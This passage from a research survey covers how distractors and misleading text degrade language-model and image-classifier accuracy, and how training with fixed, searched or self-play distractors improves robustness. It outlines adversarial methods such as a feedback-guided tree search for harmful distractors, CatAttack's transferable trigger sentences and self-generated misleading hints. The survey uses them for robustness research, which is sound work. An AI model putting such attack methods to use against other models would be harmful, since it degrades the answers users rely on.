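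The choice of training documents may matter less for stronger models. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions from search results and compared several ways of choosing the documents. On one set of questions, the gap between the best and worst of four choices shrank from 14.65 points to 4.36 as the models became more capable. Across four sets, Llama-3-8B gave the exact answer to an average of 49.2% of questions after training with the top search result, 48.3% with a random result for the same question, and 45.9% with documents from a different question's results.

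A random result for the same question may well be relevant, so these figures do not mean that training works with any irrelevant text. Much of the gain from fine-tuning is also unrelated to distractors. Training an older model, Llama-2-7B, with documents chosen because they contained the answer raised its exact-match score from 2.2% to 39.3%, probably in large part because it learned to give short answers in the expected form.

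Another option is to teach a model to label what is irrelevant. In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to turn maths problems in Bangla into graphs of calculations that mark which quantities are distractors. A program then calculates the answer from the quantities that the final step depends on. The researchers added no distractors to the training problems, which contained an average of 0.21 irrelevant quantities each, compared with 2.7 in the test problems with distractors.

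To isolate the effect of the labels, Al Nazi and colleagues trained the same models to write graphs without them. On one of the two test sets, the labels changed accuracy without distractors by less than a percentage point. With distractors, the labels raised accuracy from 39.5% to 42.4% for the smaller model and from 60.4% to 65.4% for the larger one. The larger model was still 11.4 points less accurate with distractors than without.

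### What decides whether the training carries over

Any feature that all the training distractors share and relevant text lacks can become a shortcut for the model. Wang and Bansal removed two such features, the distractors' fixed position and their fixed set of fake answers. Wording can be another, since some models rejected any sentence that resembled the question.

A model can also learn to recognise distractors by their subject. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, criticise an earlier set of maths problems in which a question about the number of cats in a pet shop also gives the humidity. A model that sees many such problems can learn that humidity never matters. In one of their problems, Albert buys two large pizzas and two small ones, and the distractor gives the number of slices in a medium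 pizza. Pizza sizes are relevant elsewhere in the problem, so the model has to check which pizzas Albert bought. Their method also rejects distractors with phrases that show they are irrelevant, such as "but he doesn't buy any".

*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) found that models rely more on shortcuts when these solve a larger share of the training questions. Developers can therefore weaken a shortcut by adding examples in which it fails. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) does this by putting the real answer phrase inside some distractors and penalising the model for selecting it there. In other examples, it removes the sentence with the answer and leaves only a distractor, so the question has no answer.

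*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompts that contain several instructions. Each training example has versions with one to three irrelevant instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data, and a separate block identifies the instruction to carry out. The correct output is the same in every version. A model that picks an instruction by its position or commanding tone will often be wrong, so training penalises both shortcuts.

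No fixed set can include every possible distractor, and some methods, such as *Seirênes* (2026), instead let the distractors evolve during training. With a fixed set, developers can check for shortcuts by keeping one kind of distractor out of training and testing on it. They can also repeat Si and colleagues' test with a sentence that looks like a distractor but states the correct answer. If accuracy falls, the model has learned to reject sentences because of their wording.

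## Why training examples cannot cover every distraction

Even a very large and varied training set contains only a tiny fraction of the distractors a model could encounter. How the model handles the rest depends on what it learned from the training set.

### The counting argument

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, made this argument for images. They describe a graphics program that draws a single object according to 13 settings, such as the position of the camera, the lighting and the object's texture. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the number of possible images is

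$$1{,}000^{13} = 10^{39}.$$

By one estimate, a person sees about $10^9$ images a year, so seeing all $10^{39}$ possible images of a single object would take $10^{30}$ years. A second object would multiply the number of images again, because it could be almost anything, appear anywhere and cover part of the first.

The same happens with text. Suppose someone puts five sentences from a pool of 10,000 irrelevant ones, in some order, before a question. If sentences can repeat, there are $10{,}000^5 = 10^{20}$ possible contexts. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about three million years to cover just this one question and pool of sentences.

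Yuille and Liu trace known errors to the limited range of contexts in training data. In one example, researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle. A network then labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird, presumably because people hold guitars more often than monkeys do, and birds are more common in jungles than guitars are. The problem is smaller where contexts vary little. In medical scans, for example, the pancreas is always close to the duodenum.

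### What the count does not prove

No data set can list every possible case because there are too many, but that does not mean a model trained on a sample must fail on the rest. There are $10^{20}$ possible pairs of whole numbers with up to ten digits, yet people learn to add them from a small number of examples because one procedure works for every pair.

A general rule of relevance could likewise handle distractors that were not in the training examples. In the problem about Jessica's age, a model that works out which quantities determine the answer can ignore the sentence about Claire's father, whatever number it contains. But training also rewards shortcuts. For example, a model trained on AddSent can learn to ignore the last sentence. Several rules can fit a finite set of examples equally well, and they may give different answers on other inputs.

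Yuille and Liu therefore looked for models that could learn from limited data and still handle new combinations. They favoured compositional models, which represent an object as parts and rules for fitting them together. These models can interpret arrangements that were not in their training data. If a bar covers part of a letter, for instance, the model can treat that part as hidden instead of classifying the shape as a different letter. Yuille and Liu cited a compositional model that read distorted, overlapping letters much better than deep networks did. But they acknowledged that the parts and rules are hard to learn, and that such models need a realistic account of how scenes produce images.

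They thought it "highly unlikely" that deep networks "in their current forms" could deal with the number of combinations. They expected that networks would need to represent different visual properties separately, but left open whether deep networks could learn to do this.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with standard networks. They trained ResNet-50 to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, while showing it only some of the combinations. Suppose the network represents each combination as the sum of one list of numbers for the colour and one for the shape. It can then work out an unseen combination from three others:

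$$u_{\text{blue square}} = u_{\text{red square}} - u_{\text{red circle}} + u_{\text{blue circle}}.$$

Uselis and colleagues proved that, with this structure, seeing each colour and each shape in two combinations is enough for a network to get all the others right. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a network could see 200 combinations and handle the remaining 9,800. If all 13 settings of the graphics program combined in this way, 13,000 lists of numbers would describe all $10^{39}$ images.

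In these experiments, networks developed this structure only when the training data contained many different values and combinations. More images of the same combinations did not help. The conditions were also favourable, because each image had a single object and the researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect. Their training data has gaps. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images with captions, combinations such as "melted apple" are rare or absent.

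Contrary to the strongest version of the forecast, networks have since become much less sensitive to some distractors without training sets anywhere near $10^{39}$ images. Qwen3-VL, for example, lost only 1.2 points on Distract-Bench. These networks differ in design and training from those of 2018, so they are not the "current forms" that Yuille and Liu had in mind. Yuille and Liu's concern about unusual contexts has held up better, since all 35 classifiers in the 2026 test by Bersch and colleagues became less accurate as backgrounds became less related to the object.

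### What random tests can establish

Developers cannot test every distractor either, but they can draw some at random and count the failures. Suppose a model answers correctly in 3,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A rate just under this limit would still produce about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The limit falls only in proportion to the number of tests:

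| Random tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate (%) | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The limit applies to the failure rate averaged over questions and distractors. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every question fails with one distractor in a thousand, or that one question in a thousand fails with every distractor. Zhang and colleagues found that the fragile questions differ from model to model.

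The calculation also assumes that distractors in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. Passing 3,000 tests with random encyclopedia sentences sets no upper limit on the failure rate with leftover web menus or old conversations. It gives even less assurance against an attacker, who can choose the distractor. If 0.1% of the $10^{20}$ contexts in the earlier example cause a failure, there are $10^{17}$ such contexts. An attacker trying contexts at random would find one after about 1,000 attempts on average, and a guided search could be faster.

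Researchers can learn more from a sample by estimating how likely each input is to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query triggers an unwanted output, then uses these probabilities to forecast the risk over a larger number of queries. A query that triggers the output 2% of the time would usually pass a single test, but its estimated probability would still show some risk.

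*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of queries whose probability of a harmful output is at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is then

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If one query in 10,000 exceeds $\tau$, the chance that at least one of 10,000 new queries will exceed it is about 63%. The study randomly split 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests, using 30% for estimation and 70% to represent later use, and the forecasts were reliable. Both parts came from the same collection, so the study did not test the forecasts on requests from a different source. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also assumes that past queries are representative of future ones. Neither study measured distraction, but the same methods could apply to the probability of a wrong answer.

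### Protection against one kind of change may not carry over

A model that learned a general rule should also resist changes that were absent from its training. Most evidence on this comes from image classifiers and changes to pixels. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack. Three limited the pixel changes by the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm, one altered the image in the form used for JPEG compression, and one was elastic deformation, which stretches and bends the image slightly. They varied the size of each type, giving 32 attacks in total, and tested every trained model against all of them.

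Training against strong elastic deformations generally improved accuracy against similar deformations but lowered it against all other types of attack. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks carried over better. Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and higher accuracy against the other four types. Kang and colleagues warn that testing an attack at only one size can be misleading, since it may look easy to resist only because it is weak.

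Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that resistance to one attack can rule out resistance to another. In their statistical model, each example belongs to class $+1$ or $-1$ and has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the class. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean of $+\eta$ for class $+1$ or $-\eta$ for class $-1$.

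Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.02$. For class $+1$, their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. Now consider an $\ell_\infty$ attack that can change every feature by $2\eta = 0.04$, and an $\ell_1$ attack whose changes can add up to 2:

| Classifier relies on | After the $\ell_\infty$ attack | After the $\ell_1$ attack |
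|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | Moves from 1 to 0.96, same answer | Moves from 1 to −1, answer flips |
| Sum of weak features | Average moves from 200 to −200, answer usually flips | Average moves from 200 to 198, answer rarely changes |

Combining the features does not solve the problem. An input whose strong feature points to $+1$ and whose weak features point to $-1$ could be an example of class $-1$ after an $\ell_1$ attack reversed the strong feature, or an example of class $+1$ after an $\ell_\infty$ attack reversed the weak ones. Any classifier that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Both attacks produce such inputs with the same probabilities, so the classifier's error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than giving the same answer every time.

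Tramèr and Boneh found milder trade-offs in networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "limit without a trade-off" is what a single network could achieve if it resisted each attack as well as a network trained only on that attack. In the last column, the attacker combines both changes in one image but scales each down, for example by using half of each limit:

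| Data and attacks | Trained on one attack, better of two | Trained on both | Limit without a trade-off | Trained on both, attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ and rotation or shift | 0.2 | 83.8 | 91.4 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 53.1 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and rotation or shift | 8.7 | 65.7 | 71.0 | 56.0 |

The first three columns count an image as correct only if the network withstands whichever of the two attacks is worse for it. Training on both attacks helps a lot but does not fully protect against their combination. A developer who trains on irrelevant captions and on extra objects should therefore also test images that contain both.

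The impossibility proof does not extend to distractors, because it relies on attacks that change the evidence so that the same altered input can come from two different classes. A distractor by definition leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a model that always answers correctly would be robust to all distractors. Any conflict between kinds of distractor must therefore come from the model or its training, as when Si and colleagues found that training on one attack often lowered accuracy on another.

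Training on some kinds of image change also makes models more robust to others. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) trained ResNet-152 on five image collections with six kinds of random change. They set the strength of each so that it lowered a standard model's accuracy by about 10 points. Training with elastic deformations, wave-like distortions or a large dot over part of the image gave the best results on changes absent from training, and also improved accuracy against adversarial attacks. Adversarial training, however, lowered accuracy on the random changes.

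This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding of poor transfer from elastic deformations. But Gulshad and colleagues used random deformations and kept clean images in the training data, while Kang and colleagues searched for harmful deformations and trained only on the attacked images. The two studies also used attacks of different strengths.

### Newer work on unforeseen attacks

Researchers now often test models on attacks left out of training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced four new attacks and found that the defences of the time gave little protection against them. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains models against one kind of $\ell_\infty$ attack, then tests them on 23 types of change, 12 of them adversarial.

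Defences tend to work best on changes similar to those seen in training. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarially trained classifiers mainly resist the types of attack they were trained on. Purification, which tries to remove the attack from an image before classifying it, did better when the type of attack changed. But accuracy dropped sharply when a purifier trained on one image collection had to clean images from another.

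*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found the same pattern in text. The study trained BERT, a language model, to detect spam disguised in a few ways. On other disguises of the same class, the model came within 2.3 points of a version trained on all of them, and it did slightly better on two. Protection against other classes, such as changes to how characters are encoded, was much weaker and less consistent. These disguises alter the message itself, so they are not distractors, but the results show that a test can overstate robustness if its new examples belong to a class the model was trained on.

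Developers can also add new attacks to the training data as they appear, as in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025). This limits how long a known weakness lasts, but developers still can't train on an attack until it has appeared.

### Adaptive Distraction: searching for the worst case

A search can find harmful distractors that a random sample would probably miss. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Distraction*, report that distractors from fixed templates or retrieved documents have only a limited effect on contemporary language models. Distractors found by searching against a model lowered accuracy by more than 45% on average. An earlier version of the paper, *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes the search in detail. For each multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

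1. A classifier discards the question if its answer looks too hard to change.
2. A language model writes one addition for each wrong option, trying to lead the target model towards that option.
3. The program rejects additions that change the question's meaning, according to an automatic check, or make it too long.
4. The target model answers each remaining version several times. If it is wrong every time, the program saves that version.
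5. Otherwise, the program picks the most promising version and returns to step 2 to extend it.

The result is a tree, because each version can branch into several longer ones. If the target model answers a version correctly a share $r$ of the time, and the version is at depth $D$ in the tree, its priority is

$$V = \frac{e^{2/r}}{D}.$$

At depth 1, a version that the model gets right half the time has a priority of about 55, compared with 12 for one it gets right 80% of the time. The program therefore builds on the distractor that caused more wrong answers. It abandons a branch when the model answers every new version correctly every time.

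Across seven models and four sets of questions, accuracy fell by an average of 45 percentage points. The drop was largest on questions about common sense and elementary science, at about 57 points each, and smallest on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, at 29 points. Huang and colleagues also compared the search with simpler methods on a sample of questions:

| Model | Original (%) | Same question, longer wording (%) | Distractor from one prompt (%) | DyVal2, an earlier method (%) | Searched distractor (%) |
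|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.0 | 72.7 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7 | 65.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9 | 83.8 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 49.5 |
| Reported average, seven models | 84.3 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 69.1 | 32.3 |

Distractors written in one attempt, without feedback from the target model, did no more harm on average than making the question longer. Templates are also written without this feedback, which may be one reason they have a weak effect on newer models. Another may be that developers can train on published templates.

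A search can try many distractors on each question. Suppose each new distractor has a 5% chance of causing an error, independently of the others. Adding one distractor per question would lower accuracy by about 5 points, but trying 50 would turn up a harmful one for 92% of the questions. The choice of which version to extend seems to matter less. The full search made the model fail on 59% of questions, compared with 53% when it chose versions without considering how often the model was right.

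The 45-point drop therefore estimates the harm a persistent opponent could do, and ordinary clutter would do much less. Discarding questions that look hard to attack can also enlarge the drop, because this filter raised the search's success rate from 59% to 82% of questions. All seven models date from 2024, so the results do not show how much accuracy models from late 2026 would lose.

Distractors found for one model also affected others. GPT-4o-mini got 18.5% of questions right with distractors it had written itself and 23.5% with those written by GPT-4o. For any two models, about 82% of questions were either vulnerable in both or resistant in both, compared with roughly half expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the changes caused by made-up words were almost unrelated from one model to another. A likely reason is that the search exploits the question's wrong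 options, which are the same for every model, while made-up words have no connection to those options.

Instructions to focus on the essential information changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +2.6 points. Fine-tuning worked much better. Huang and colleagues collected about 1,200 pairs of right and wrong answers to questions with searched distractors and divided them into training and test sets. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the right answer in each pair more likely relative to the wrong one:

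| Model | Accuracy with distractors before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 25.7 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 44.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.5 | 68.0 |

Phi-3.5-mini did better than the untrained GPT-4o, which scored 56.8%. Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to better focus rather than new knowledge, because most questions the models originally got wrong stayed wrong.

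The test distractors came from the same search as the training ones, and neither set changed during training, so the gains do not show how well the trained models would handle distractors found by a new search. Self-play methods address this by continuing to produce distractors as the model learns.

### CatAttack: sentences that work on many problems

An attacker may not need to find a new distraction for every question. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) used one model's gradients to find short sequences of tokens that caused errors on many inputs and also worked on other models. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for ordinary sentences that would do the same. Their method, CatAttack, needs only a model's answers, not its weights.

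The researchers searched for text that would cause wrong answers from DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than a reasoning model. GPT-4o added text to maths problems that V3 could solve and revised it until V3 gave a wrong answer, up to a limit of 20 revisions. This worked for 574 of 1,618 problems. When the researchers gave those 574 altered problems to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, it also answered 114 of them (about 20%) wrongly.

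Some of these failures were not true distraction errors. Human reviewers found that only 60% of the problems R1 got wrong still had their original meaning, even though GPT-4o had instructions to preserve it. Automatic checks of meaning, including the one in Adaptive Distraction, therefore need human review.

Rajeev and colleagues chose three sentences from the valid cases that did not depend on any particular problem: a piece of general advice, an unrelated fact, and a question that suggests a wrong number. They added each sentence to 225 other problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without the sentences, but at least one of the three caused an error on 4.5% of the problems. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, at least one caused an error on 8.0%, almost three times that model's normal error rate.

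Part of this increase may come from giving the model three chances to fail. If errors were independent, a model with a 1.5% error rate would make at least one error in three attempts 4.4% of the time, even with no added text. In practice, errors often recur on the same problems, so the right comparison is probably lower than 4.4%. The results for single sentences avoid this difficulty:

| Added sentence | R1's error rate relative to normal | Smaller model's error rate relative to normal |
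|---|---|---|
| General advice | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Unrelated fact | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Suggested number | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |

The paper's summary says that the unrelated fact about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but these figures do not support that. There is better evidence that the general advice and the suggested number transfer, though a doubling from 1.5% to 3% is a difference of only three or four of the 225 problems.

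The added sentences also lengthened some answers, which raises the cost of using a model even when the answer is right. Responses were more than twice as long as those to the original problem in 16.2% of cases for R1 and 9.9% for OpenAI's o1. Some of this could be ordinary variation, since a reasoning model's answers also differ in length when the same problem is repeated unchanged.

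## Training against distractors that adapt to the model

Fixed distractors become less useful as the model learns to handle them. Some recent methods therefore use self-play, in which one model both writes new misleading text and learns to resist it. These methods rely on reinforcement learning, which can improve robustness even when the distractors are fixed, so a gain from self-play may come from the changing distractors, the reinforcement learning, or both.

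### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy written answers. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution. In a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times. Attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

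$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

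### One model writes the hints and solves the problems

*Seirênes*, from May 2026, uses this kind of training on maths problems. One model has two roles, solver and hint writer, which share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. For each problem, training works as follows:

1. The solver attempts the problem eight times without a hint.
2. The hint writer produces two hints that sound plausible but lead towards a wrong answer.
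3. The solver attempts the problem eight times with each hint. The correct answer stays the same.
4. The training program updates the model on the clean attempts, the attempts with hints, and the hints themselves.

The hint writer's reward is the fall in the solver's success rate. If $\hat p(q)$ is the success rate on problem $q$ without a hint and $\hat p(q,h)$ is the rate with hint $h$, the reward is

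$$\hat p(q) - \hat p(q,h).$$

If the solver is right in 7 of 8 attempts without the hint and 3 of 8 with it, the reward is $7/8 - 3/8 = 0.5$. If all 8 attempts with the hint succeed instead, the reward is $7/8 - 8/8 = -0.125$.

The hint writer's reward can't exceed the solver's success rate without a hint. If the solver gets a problem right only once in eight attempts, a hint that makes every attempt fail earns just 0.125. The solver would probably have failed anyway, so its failure is weak evidence that the hint misled it. Very easy problems also give little reward if the solver succeeds with and without the hint. The hint writer therefore gains most on problems that the solver usually solves but gets wrong when misled.

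Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the solver is right half the time with or without a hint, the reward for that hint has a standard deviation of 0.25. Harmless hints earn zero on average, but many earn a positive or negative reward by chance, so the hint writer needs many examples to learn what works.

The hint writer replaces the search for the worst distractor in the adversarial training objective. It writes only two candidates per problem, and neither is necessarily the worst.

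### Hints that mislead

The hints are often half true. One problem asks for all triples of positive integers $(a,b,c)$ for which $ab-c$, $bc-a$ and $ca-b$ are powers of 2. There are 16, counting different orders separately. The hint is to set $a=b=c$ "by symmetry". This correctly gives $(2,2,2)$, which the hint describes as probably the only solution. The model found all 16 triples without the hint. With it, the model still looked for other solutions but missed the six orderings of $(2,6,11)$.

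This hint makes a false claim about the solution, so it is closer to counterfactual context than to a distractor. The solver has to check the claim to resist it, whereas with a distractor, such as a sentence about someone else's shampoo, it only has to notice that the content is irrelevant.

Hints from the trained four-billion-parameter model also misled stronger models. They lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 78.4% to 73.2%, and GPT-5.1's from 39.6% to 35.7%. This test did not include hints from the model before training, so it does not show how much training made its hints more misleading.

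### Static and evolving hints

*Seirênes* tests whether the hints need to change by training Qwen3-4B in four ways: without hints, with static hints that the model wrote before training, with static hints from Gemini 3 Flash, and with evolving hints. Both static sets helped, but the evolving hints produced the highest accuracy.

The training records suggest why. The next table gives the percentage of training steps in which the hints lowered the solver's success rate by more than 5 points:

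| Hints | First half of training (%) | Second half (%) | Longest run of such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, from the model itself | 8.7 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Static, from Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Evolving | 18.4 | 20.4 | 11 |

The static hints lost most of their effect as the solver improved, while the evolving ones kept theirs. But the evolving hints were also stronger in the first half, so part of their advantage may come from being harder rather than from changing.

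The comparison also measures accuracy on clean competition problems, not robustness to distractors. Training with evolving hints raised Qwen3-4B's average on seven maths benchmarks from 47.8% to 58.0%, while two forms of ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training budget reached 52.1% and 53.7%. Practice with misleading hints therefore made the model better at maths in general.

### Results on other kinds of distractor

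To test robustness more directly, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write distractors for three other sets of questions, using prompts unrelated to those in training. The first set consists of school maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. The other two are multiple-choice tests from the research on Adaptive Distraction.

| Questions | Accuracy lost before training (points) | Accuracy lost after training (points) |
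|---|---|---|
| School maths with irrelevant sentences (GSMIR) | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 19.03 | 16.21 |
| Average | 10.46 | 8.06 |

The average loss fell by about a quarter, mostly through improvement on the general knowledge questions. This is encouraging because the model had trained only on maths. The loss did not improve on the maths problems with irrelevant sentences. The original model lost only 3 points there, so it had little to gain. Learning to check false claims may also do little to help a model ignore irrelevant facts.

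The table in *Seirênes* compares the trained model with the original and with three models trained with helpful hints. It does not include a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or with static hints, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from evolving the hints.

The models trained with helpful hints lost 10.5 to 11.2 points on average, about the same as the original model or slightly more. One of them lost 7.4 points on the maths problems, compared with 3.0 for the original. The researchers suggest that training with helpful hints may teach a model to trust whatever accompanies a question, but they did not test this explanation.

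### Recovering from a corrupted solution

In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) put the misleading text inside the model's own reasoning. They start with a correct solution and cut it at the beginning, or after a quarter, half or three quarters of its length. The same model, acting as a "polluter", rewrites roughly the next tenth of the solution to include a misleading step. The model must then continue from the corrupted text and reach the right answer.

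The polluter earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Li and colleagues use only problems that the model solved in all four trial attempts, so a later failure probably comes from the corrupted step. This filter serves much the same purpose as subtracting the success rate with hints from the clean success rate.

At first the model almost never recovers, which leaves reinforcement learning with little to learn from. Suppose it recovers 1% of the time and makes eight attempts. The chance of at least one recovery is

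$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.08.$$

In the other 92% of cases, all eight attempts fail and every advantage is zero. Li and colleagues therefore show the model the original and corrupted steps side by side and ask it to write a short repair. They then train it to produce this repair when it sees only the corrupted version.

Training on repairs written by GPT-5 worked less well than training on the model's own repairs. The model assigned GPT-5's wording a lower probability than its own, and by the paper's calculation, a training step on an improbable repair raises the chance of recovery by less. Training on GPT-5's repairs also changed the model's internal representations more and lowered accuracy more on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

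The results for Qwen3-8B, in percent, show how much the repairs matter:

| Test | Before training | Self-play without repairs | With GPT-5's repairs | With its own repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering from a step corrupted by GPT-5 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 66.9 | 98.7 |
| Finding and explaining errors in maths solutions | 18.2 | 26.9 | 40.7 | 95.1 |
| Common-sense questions with altered wording | 22.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 96.3 |
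| Clean school maths problems | 84.9 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.7 |

GPT-5 wrote none of the corrupted steps in training, so the first row shows that the model can handle errors from a different writer. The second row shows transfer to a different task. The four columns do not show how much the changing polluter contributed, because the three trained versions all used self-play and differed only in their repairs.

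The common-sense result needs some caution. The test mainly uses questions that the model answered correctly in all four attempts with the original wording. After mild rewording, the model's accuracy before training was only 22.1%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Such a large drop could partly reflect a problem with the form of the answers, which training might have fixed without making the model much better at understanding altered questions.

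A corrupted step also differs from a distractor because it replaces part of a correct solution with an error. The main results include no separate scores for irrelevant additions, so the method's near-perfect recovery rate is weak evidence of how well a model would ignore an unrelated document.

### NoisyBench

Unrelated documents are a main subject of the January 2026 study by Lee and colleagues. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven existing tests of four abilities: answering from documents, reasoning, using tools, and alignment, which here includes avoiding social bias. Each of its 2,766 questions appears without distractors, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with a hard distractor. Most distractors are more than 12,000 tokens long.

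The study's headline loss of up to 80% comes from one small DeepSeek model and, as explained earlier, depends on using a harmonic mean. Losses also vary widely between tasks. With hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that combine several documents and from 74.8 to 25.2 on retail customer-service tasks, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition maths.

Lee and colleagues warn that even random distractors can make a model misaligned, and cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the test of social bias. But that fall occurred with hard distractors. The score was 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with unrelated chats.

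With search and calculation tools, the models did better on clean inputs than without them, but worse when distractors were present. An agent may search for the wrong thing because of a distractor, then treat the results as evidence in its next step.

Lee and colleagues also tested how accuracy varies with the length of a model's reasoning. They sampled five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. On clean inputs, longer answers were more accurate on some tests and less accurate on others. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every test they examined. They conclude that more test-time compute (letting a model reason for longer) does harm in noisy settings, but their test, like a similar one by Gema and colleagues, shows only a correlation.

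### A reward for finding the useful text

Lee and colleagues then tested possible remedies. Prompting had inconsistent effects, even with a prompt designed to help models use information from long inputs. Methods that repeatedly rewrite the prompt or keep notes between questions helped little. Supervised fine-tuning mostly lowered scores, as described earlier.

They also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. A model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether it used the right passage, remembered the answer or guessed. When an answer is wrong, the reward also can't show whether the model was distracted or never knew the answer.

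Their rationale-aware reward addresses this by also checking which information the model used. During its reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information into a marked section. A second model compares this section with a reference text and scores it 1 or 0, and this score is added to the reward for the final answer. A model that answers correctly but quotes the distractor therefore earns less than one that also finds the helpful information.

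The training set, NoisyInstruct, presents questions alone, with a helpful text, with a distractor, or with both. Lee and colleagues prepared the distractors in advance, so they do not adapt to the model.

The table gives the ordinary mean of the eleven test scores, calculated from the individual results, instead of the paper's harmonic mean:

| Model | Distractors | Before training | Prompting only | Answer reward | Answer and rationale rewards |
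|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 46.6 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Unrelated chats | 43.0 | 42.8 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | 34.4 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 36.2 | 39.7 | 42.6 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Unrelated chats | 37.2 | 34.0 | 35.2 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard | 26.8 | 33.2 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
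| Qwen3-30B | Random documents | 52.6 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Unrelated chats | 53.7 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
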